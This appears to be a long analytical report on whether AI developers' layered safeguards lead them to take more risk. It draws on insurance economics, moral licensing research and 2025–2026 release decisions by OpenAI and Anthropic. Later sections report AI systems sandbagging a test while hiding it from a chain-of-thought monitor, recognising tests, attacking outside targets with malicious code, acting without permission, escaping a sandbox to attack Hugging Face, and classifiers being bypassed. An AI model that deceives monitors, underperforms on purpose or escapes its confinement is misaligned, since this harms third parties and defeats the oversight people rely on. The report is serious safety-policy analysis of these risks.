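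If the firm is right about the 15%, society's expected loss rises from zero to $1.5 billion, and people outside the firm bear $1.35 billion of that. The safeguards made the model 40% less dangerous but increased the expected loss, because the firm wouldn't have released the model without them. If the true chance is still 25%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion.

This firm releases the model whenever it estimates the chance of disaster at below 20%. If the firm's profit is the only benefit, society gains from the release only when the chance is below 2%. The dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe is the range in between, where the firm releases the model even though society does not gain.

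A firm that already estimated the chance of harm at 18% would have released the model anyway, so safeguards that cut the chance to 8% would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion.

### What liability and insurance would change

The obvious remedy is to make the firm pay for all the damage. The table shows how much the firm expects to pay under several arrangements, in millions of dollars. The firm releases the model if it expects to pay less than the $200 million it would gain.

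| Arrangement | Cost at 25% risk | Cost at 15% risk | Cost at 1% risk | When it releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 10% of the loss | 250 | 150 | 10 | Below 20% |
| Bears the whole loss and can pay it | 2,500 | 1,500 | 100 | Below 2% |
| Liable for the whole loss but has only $1 billion | 250 | 150 | 10 | Below 20% |
| Fully insured, at a premium that matches the risk | 2,500 | 1,500 | 100 | Below 2% |
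| Fully insured, at a flat premium of $50 million | 50 | 50 | 50 | Always |

Full liability solves the problem if the firm has enough money. A firm with only $1 billion can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so it behaves as it did before. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance can help because the firm pays for the danger in advance, whether or not a disaster happens. But if the premium doesn't depend on the risk, insurance makes things worse, because the firm then releases the model even at 25%, which it wouldn't have done uninsured.

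Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers prevent more harm than they cause through moral hazard. Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect a firm, refuse to cover it, require it to pay part of any loss, or fund safety research that its whole industry can use. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to do the most good by insuring against catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because those people can't punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere.

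He doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem with the largest developers, and worries more about the race for market share and overconfident founders. The most insurance any company can buy seems to be about $20 billion, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. The share of a disaster's costs these companies would bear probably depends mostly on what courts hold them liable for, which California's lawsuit against OpenAI may help to clarify.

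AI developers are unlikely to be taking risks at an insurer's expense at present. According to Trout, existing policies probably cover most small losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements, but exclusions and payment limits leave the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. He wants governments to require coverage for these, ideally from a specialized insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would have to judge safeguards better than the developers do. In the example, if the insurer also trusts the safeguards too much and estimates a 15% risk at 1%, the premium is only $100 million and the firm goes ahead.

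### Banks and oil drillers

Some of the best evidence on moral hazard comes from banks. Between 1907 and 1917, before federal deposit insurance existed, eight American states passed laws to insure bank deposits. Only state-chartered banks could join, so insured and uninsured banks operated in the same towns. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) compares insured and uninsured banks using records from about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks. It also includes banks in neighboring states without insurance, to account for changes that affected state banks everywhere.

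Insured banks lent out more of their assets, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Depositors had previously avoided weak banks, but they seem to have stopped checking once they had insurance. In states that adopted insurance early, state banks' deposits grew by 31% relative to national banks' deposits between 1907 and 1912, compared with 2% in uninsured states. Crop prices soared during the First World War, and insured banks made loans that depended on prices staying high. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insurance systems collapsed and depositors lost money.

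Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that had no effect until the states passed further laws some years later. If local conditions had caused both the laws and the growth in deposits, state banks should have started growing quickly in 1909, but the large increase in deposits came only when insurance began.

Calomiris and Jaremski describe a smaller study by Aldunate that reached a different result. He compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began, and found that insured banks attracted more deposits but not that they took more risk or failed more often. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to his small sample and short period. One year may not be enough time for a bank to change its lending and for the bad loans to fail.

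Like an AI safeguard, deposit insurance reduces a real danger, in this case bank runs. It also removed a source of outside discipline by giving depositors less reason to check on their banks, and visible safety work might similarly reassure an AI company's customers or investors. But deposit insurance pays people after a loss, and most AI safeguards don't. A customer who trusts an output filter still suffers if it fails, so she has more reason to keep checking than an insured depositor does.

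Mandatory insurance led small Texas oil and gas drillers to take less risk, because it made them responsible for losses they could previously avoid. From 2001, Texas required drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage that they couldn't afford to pay for themselves. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and that they produced less. Some of the improvement came from the worst small drillers leaving the business. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that large drillers' violations of water protection rules didn't noticeably change, so an industry-wide improvement is unlikely to explain the small firms' better records.

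The Texas result supports the reasoning behind the table, since firms took less risk once they had to pay for it in advance. It probably applies better to small AI developers than to large ones, whose assets make them more like the large drillers. Neither the banks nor the drillers had installed something like a filter and then taken more risk because of it, so these cases address only half of the worked example, which is how much behavior depends on who pays.

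### Do good deeds license bad ones?

Moral licensing could increase risk-taking even in a company that would pay for all the damage. Monin and Miller (2001) reported three of the first experiments on it in *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*. In one, some participants first got to reject openly sexist claims, and they then leaned more toward hiring a man for work usually seen as male than participants who hadn't had that chance. In another, participants who could first choose a woman or a Black candidate for a neutral job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job that seemed to suit the majority.

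The third experiment found that people who had shown themselves to be unprejudiced were more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion, even to an audience that didn't know what they had done. Their earlier behavior therefore seems to have changed how they saw themselves, not just how they expected others to see them.

In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) reports that the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations ($d = 0.31$). With an effect that size, there is about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person who has just done something good will behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't. If good deeds made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

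Even this modest effect may be exaggerated. The studies had an average of 81 participants, or about 40 in each group if there were two. An experiment that small would detect a true effect of 0.31 only a little over a quarter of the time, because its result would be statistically significant only if it measured an effect of about 0.45 or more. If journals prefer significant results, they will mostly publish overestimates.

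Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias in two ways. The first used the relationship between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and gave an effect of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The second estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published, adjusted for that, and gave an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high. If the effect is 0.18, a person who had done something good would behave worse than a person who hadn't about 55% of the time.

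Kuper and Bott also note that several large replications found no effect or a much smaller one. Donnelly reports that Many Labs 3, which repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, did reproduce Monin and Miller's effect, but at a smaller size. Licensing probably occurs in some circumstances, but it is too weak and unpredictable to assume that any particular good deed will cause it.

Whether safety work leads an AI company to take more risk may depend on what the work cost and who saw it. Donnelly cites work by Gneezy and colleagues suggesting that good deeds that cost nothing lead to licensing, whereas costly ones lead people to keep behaving well. If so, an executive who announces a safety pledge might be more prone to licensing than one who has just canceled a profitable launch. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, assumes that licensing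 depends on reputation and predicts larger effects when other people are watching. Publicity about safety would then be riskier than quiet work, though Monin and Miller's third experiment suggests that licensing doesn't require an audience.

Participants in these experiments never had to decide how much danger to impose on other people. A student who makes a biased hiring choice in a laboratory also has no colleagues who might object, while an executive who wants to release a model usually does.

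### From people to firms

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for licensing in companies and found that firms that had behaved in socially responsible ways were more likely to behave irresponsibly later. The tendency was stronger at firms whose chief executives tried to project a moral image, as Nealon explained in a University of California news release.

Ormiston and Wong studied how companies treat the people affected by them, which covers much more than safety. A link between past good conduct and later bad conduct could also have several causes. A large company has more opportunities for both than a small one, and more journalists watching it. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship*, a later conference paper, draws on research suggesting that irresponsible behavior also leads firms to do good works to make up for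 it. A firm that repeatedly misbehaves and then makes amends would show the same pattern as one whose good works cause its misbehavior.

A firm may plan the bad conduct before the safety work. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found in experiments that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. Similarly, a company that has already decided on a dangerous release might announce a safety program beforehand. Canceling the program wouldn't make the release safer, because the program didn't cause the decision to release.

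*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a review of the research, discusses Volkswagen and Enron. Volkswagen had published well-received reports about making its cars greener before its misconduct came to light, and Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, was a leading philanthropist. Both cases are consistent with moral licensing, but they are equally consistent with deliberate image-building. Researchers also chose them because of the scandals, so we can't infer from them how many companies with green reports or generous executives behaved well.

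A study of banks is a closer parallel to AI safety work because it concerns people whose job was to control risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, examined American banks that appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, when regulators were trying to limit risk-taking. These banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then rose sharply.

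Pernell and her colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the risk officers themselves favored derivatives. According to an American Sociological Association news release, they stopped trying to minimize risk and instead tried to maximize profits by shrinking the financial cushions that protected the banks. They saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the permitted limit. The second is licensing, in which other managers became less careful about risk because the bank had appointed someone to look after it.

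The first explanation doesn't depend on moral licensing, and an AI company could have the same problem if it judged its safety staff by how quickly they got models approved. The second could also be social shirking, since a trader who expects the risk officer to catch his mistakes has a reason to be careless even if he doesn't feel virtuous. Banks that planned to trade more derivatives may also have been more likely to hire a risk officer. The study is a good reason to ask what a new safety executive will do, but it is weaker evidence that appointing one makes other employees reckless.

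### Pledges and departures at AI companies

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-documented safety pledge of any AI company. It set up a team, Superalignment, to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members.

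Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that share. Managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but later described the pledge as one to AI safety in general rather than to that team.

The pledge was vague enough to be hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 5% a year, 20% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, 1% or 2% would have been on schedule, and according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about that much, on the oldest hardware.

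Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, said he quit because he had gradually lost trust in leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman.

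Leike's statement is evidence of commercial pressure, which hardly anyone disputes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But Leike complained that the company did too little safety work, and didn't claim that the work had made managers more willing to take risks. Kokotajlo's complaint was about trust, as were the staff memos about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

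Licensing could still have played a part. Effron's review found that people can feel licensed by good deeds they only plan to do, so the pledge might have made OpenAI's leaders more comfortable putting products first. But even without licensing, a company under commercial pressure would probably have made the pledge to attract researchers and then spent the computing power on products. Office politics is a third possibility. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence, though another said the team had been short from the start.

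Comparing safety spending with risk-taking over time wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". If a company does this, its safety work and the danger of its models will both increase every year, even if neither causes the other. The timing of developers' changes to their safety policies is similarly ambiguous on its own.

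Surveying employees would help answer this question, but AI companies have published little survey evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published safety policies and gives xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because its policy is the only one that mentions surveying employees. However, that survey covers employees' views on future developments in AI, such as benchmark results, so it would not show whether safety work affects how much risk they are willing to take.

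An experiment could help distinguish licensing from risk compensation. Researchers could ask managers at several AI companies whether they would release the same hypothetical model, which is good at hacking. Before answering, some would read about their company's work on protecting children, some about its safeguards against hacking, and some about neither. If those who read about protecting children approved the release more often than those who read about neither, that would suggest licensing, because protecting children doesn't make hacking less dangerous. If only those who read about the hacking safeguards approved it more often, that would suggest risk compensation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Kuper and Bott's higher estimate, the researchers would need nearly 500 people in each group, probably more managers than the leading companies could provide.

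## Have layered safeguards been used to justify releasing more capable models?

AI companies have published little about how their managers weigh danger, but much about why they released particular models. In these documents, developers clearly cite layered safeguards as a reason for release. It is harder to tell whether they would have held back the same models without the safeguards, and harder still to tell whether the releases made the world more dangerous.

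### The release rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also minimize the risks during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require.

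Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a similar rule, based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guards the model's files against opportunistic thieves. At ASL-3, the defenses must be suitable against sophisticated attackers other than governments. A model requires ASL-3 protections if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic can't yet show that it is well below one.

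Under either rule, a developer can defend a release by showing that the model is too weak to do severe harm, or that safeguards will prevent the harm it could do. As models improve, the first argument becomes harder to make, so developers have to rely more on safeguards. *Path to Astra*, *Activating ASL3 protections* and similar documents mostly make the second argument.

Both companies wrote these rules themselves and decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical essay from May 2025, pointed out that such policies were voluntary because the United States had no binding regulation of the most advanced AI.

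### Two precautionary releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed that much protection. The critical essay cites a *Time* article reporting that safety evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing ASL-3 before any of its models required it, because it expected upcoming models might.

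Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse include classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories, which block dangerous uses as they happen. More powerful classifiers look for attempted bypasses outside the live conversation. Some users get a version whose answers these classifiers don't restrict. Anthropic worries more about universal bypasses than about a single leaked answer. AISI's experts had found universal bypasses in every system they tested by the end of 2025.

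OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and connect to a user's files. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treats the launch as High in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In a statement quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, OpenAI lists the layers it added for biology, including training to refuse requests that could serve good or bad purposes, always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors, and a process for acting against users who break the rules.

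*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, says OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company's case for safety now rested on them and not only on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. But the analysis also found that ChatGPT agent did about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released o3 without classifying it as High, so it could plausibly have argued that the new model was below that threshold too. If OpenAI would have made that argument, the release would have happened anyway, and the extra safeguards made it safer.

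The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without waiting for proof. It also said it was still unclear whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer the same level of capability to all its users, once it had new safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse".

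About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released a new model of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had additional safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and limited distribution. On September 1, Anthropic released a more capable successor, also in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, and says that Fable's extra safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

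Fable and Mythos share the same underlying abilities, so Anthropic's reason for offering only one of them widely must be the safeguards, or something that goes with them. This comparison is unusually direct evidence of how safeguards affect a release decision, because when two models differ in both ability and safeguards, it is hard to know which difference led to the decision.

*Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, mentions one other possibility. Some observers suspected that Anthropic stressed the danger to persuade customers that it had the most powerful technology. The commentary treats the split as reasonable while security teams continue their work. Its greater concern is that Anthropic also limited Fable's help to developers building technology that might compete with its own. That restriction shows that the limits a company calls safeguards need not all reduce the danger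 to the public. Anthropic revised the restriction quickly, since the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for the June models mentions an "initial version" only two days after the launch.

In July, outside testers at FAR.AI found no universal bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, though they tried only publicly documented attacks. The safeguards also had drawbacks for ordinary users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models, calls Fable the best model available but gives four good reasons often not to use it. He adds that it wasn't easy for Anthropic to find any way to release a model of this class.

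### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the best-documented case. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

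A model is Critical for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. It broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official version in another 12. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

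In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company had considered the danger of people using Astra to attack others and of Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The table lists the main layers of safeguards, with evidence from that announcement and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model.

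| Layer | What it does | Evidence OpenAI offered | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model turn down forbidden requests | Refused 91.5% of adversarial hacking prompts, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models |
| Misuse monitor | Finds conversations on dangerous topics, then judges and blocks harmful answers | Tests on difficult cases that experts had checked | Searches found new bypasses, which OpenAI then worked to close |
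| Alignment training | Makes the model respect limits on its task | No attempts to attack a decoy system, against 56% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol | The model often notices that it may be in a test |
| Misalignment monitor | Reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task | Caught every attack on the decoy when it could see the actions | Harm can occur before it reacts, and some staged sabotage got past it |
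| Account enforcement | Restricts or bans risky users | A stricter setting for risky cases scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers on biology | It is a coarse tool that can also catch defenders |
| Vetted access | Reserves advanced hacking work for approved users | Ordinary access completed 2.4% of test requests for exploits, approved access 92% | Someone could steal an approved user's account |

The refusal figure is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran this test without its other safeguards, so the result covers only the refusal layer. The company doesn't claim that refusals alone are enough, and it trained the biology refusals separately from the filters so that the two would be less likely to fail together.

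One layer, monitoring, had become less reliable since the previous model. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor given only Astra's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor detected nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for the earlier model.

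OpenAI acknowledges the decline in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company decided to release Astra anyway because its alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. It thus accepted a weaker monitoring layer because it trusted the alignment layer more.

That trade makes sense only if the alignment tests are still reliable, and the same change in the model could undermine both layers. A model may behave well in tests because it recognizes them, and if it can also control its written reasoning, it may not reveal that it has recognized them. Apollo Research, an outside tester, saw Astra express awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

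OpenAI did check for this in a simulation of its employees' coding tasks. After it left out every case in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but the check can't account for awareness that a model never wrote down.

### What outside testers found

Four private companies tried to break Astra's safeguards with more information than an ordinary attacker would have, such as which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new bypasses that produced help with hacking. The company says it addressed them, but thinks some universal bypasses probably exist for any model of this kind.

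SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The protected model allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These are averages over many kinds of request, and SecureBio had noted in earlier tests that answers to requests that weren't refused vary widely in how dangerous they are.

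AISI's results were the most troubling. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside targets, for example by inventing identities to win the trust of software developers and then sending them malicious code. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so AISI couldn't tell how much it would do this in reality. (The contrast with the decoy test, where Astra never strayed, suggests that good behavior in one test may not carry over to another.)

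Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's capabilities but not its safeguards. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Irregular's result makes the Critical rating look somewhat cautious, though OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break into hardened software.

At launch, OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work. Everyone else got a version that might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that had nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool might have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task would stop for customers who connect their own software to the model.

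### When developers held back

A company that used safeguards only as an excuse would presumably never find them inadequate. OpenAI found them inadequate several times in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that had failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI says it withdrew employees' access to the model, built new tests, improved its training and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

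A larger pause followed the Hugging Face breach that month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Both the delay and the safeguards that ended it were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

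In late September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did so because the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI had also just paused training on its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, after an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

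This cancellation is the best counterexample to the claim that developers use each layer to excuse weakness in another. OpenAI could have argued that the monitors, filters and account enforcement already in place for Astra made up for a less obedient model, but it didn't. However, it may also have lost little by holding the model back. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users, and the company still had a new flagship to sell. It also hopes to train later models from the same base.

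Most of the other delays ended once OpenAI had added more safeguards, which is how the release rule is supposed to work. These delays support the idea that safeguards lead to more capable releases, because the more often a company really holds a model back for lack of safeguards, the more likely it is that adding them allowed the next release. A critic who thinks the rules are only for show must believe that the models would have come out anyway, and therefore that the safeguards didn't cause the releases.

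### Changing the rules

Developers can also loosen the requirement to have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

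A company that will proceed with or without adequate safeguards has less reason than the cautious lab in Trammell's model to treat a new safeguard as permission to proceed. But it is also more likely to build something dangerous while its safeguards are poor. Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview two months after dropping the pledge, so it was still willing to hold back in some cases.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed stricter conditions, under which developers would have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of the most advanced models. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards,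 working practices and the investigation of incidents.

The proposal would move the decision earlier. A rule that applies only at release does not protect against a model that escapes during training, as the summer's events showed. Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's version would be enough, but thought that if OpenAI fully carried it out, the industry would be far ahead of where it was.

By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review between each stage and the next, as a model moves from training in isolation to use by employees and then by the public. The company now does its most advanced training without live internet access. It relies more on isolation and monitoring early, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once people are using the model. The final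 judgment remains internal. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Carlsmith's proposal would instead have a neutral outside party certify the work.

Competition is the other difficulty, because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, described a proposal by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI for capability thresholds shared by several developers. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Common rules would let each lab know what the others had to do. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, an area in which Astra had become worse. The proposal did not specify where the threshold would be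 or how a developer could pass.

### Did the safeguards cause the releases?

The companies' statements show whether they cited safeguards as a reason for release. We can only infer whether they would have held the models back without those safeguards, and the answer differs between the four releases.

| Release | Threshold | Would the developer have held it back without the safeguards? | Main reason to think so |
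|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution | Possibly | The rule applied until Anthropic could rule the danger out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Doubtful | OpenAI had already released models with similar test results |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A class of models that Anthropic said posed significant risks | Probably, for the general public | Anthropic had kept the previous model of this class from the public |
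| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in hacking | Probably, for some time | OpenAI delayed the model while it strengthened its safeguards |

Even the stronger cases show only that safeguards led to an earlier release, perhaps only slightly earlier. If OpenAI had been unable to build the new monitor, it might have waited six months, released a weaker version of Astra, or decided that its existing safeguards were sufficient. Competition makes a long wait less likely. If a developer would have released the model without the new safeguards after waiting three months, having them gives it three more months of sales and exposes the public to the protected model for that extra time.

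Developers can reasonably defend this practice because conditional release is the purpose of their policies. A requirement to hold a model back until it is safe enough would be pointless if the company couldn't release it after that. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". The companies also aren't hiding this reasoning, since their policies announced it in advance.

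The reply shows that the link between safeguards and releases isn't evidence of bad faith, but it doesn't show that "safe enough" was the right standard or that the companies correctly judged that their models met it.

### Did total risk rise?

This question is open mainly for Fable 5 and Astra, which would probably not have reached the public when they did without their safeguards.

For hacking, the answer depends on both how much harm attackers do with the model and how much defenders prevent with it. Suppose criminals would make 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, 1% would get past its safeguards, and each success would do $2 million more damage than the criminals could have done with other tools. That adds $200 million of harm a year. Suppose also that security teams would use the model to find and fix flaws, preventing $150 million of harm. The table compares this release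 with some alternatives, using invented figures in millions of dollars.

| Decision | Harm from misuse | Harm prevented by defenders | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it only to vetted defenders | 10 | 120 | −110 |
| Release it, 1% of attempts succeed | 200 | 150 | +50 |
| Release it, 0.5% of attempts succeed | 100 | 150 | −50 |

Halving the success rate turns a harmful release into a beneficial one compared with withholding the model. But in both cases the public would be safer still if the company gave the model only to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A developer can therefore be right that its release reduced risk, while a critic is right that a narrower release would have reduced it more. (The table leaves out the model's ordinary benefits, which are the main reason to release it widely.)

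Astra falls between the last three rows. OpenAI released the model to the public but limited most of its exploit-writing to approved users, so it tried to get much of the defensive benefit with less misuse. Its published tests suggest that the restriction works on ordinary requests. They don't report how many determined attackers there are, what share succeed over weeks of trying, or how much harm defenders have prevented.

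The comparison also depends on how soon an equally capable open model becomes available. AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in hacking. If attackers could get an equally capable model without safeguards four months after the release, only about $67 million of the year's $200 million in harm would count against the release. Some of the benefit to defenders would also have to be excluded, since they could use the open model too.

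These figures exclude harm from the model's own unauthorized actions, which may be the larger danger with Astra. They also exclude any effect on rivals, who may rush to match a successful release. Based on the public evidence, it is reasonable to believe that safeguards helped Astra and Fable 5 reach the public sooner, but it is unknown whether this raised total risk.

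## Did trust in one safeguard lead AI developers to neglect others?

The layered safeguards that OpenAI cited when it released Astra apply to a finished model. Its experimental models had far fewer in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and had never applied others to it, so the company depended heavily on the isolation. It is harder to show that OpenAI neglected the other safeguards because it trusted the isolation, since nearly all public information about its decisions comes from the company itself.

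### What the two investigations covered

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter essay, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, nearly all from July 7 to 13.

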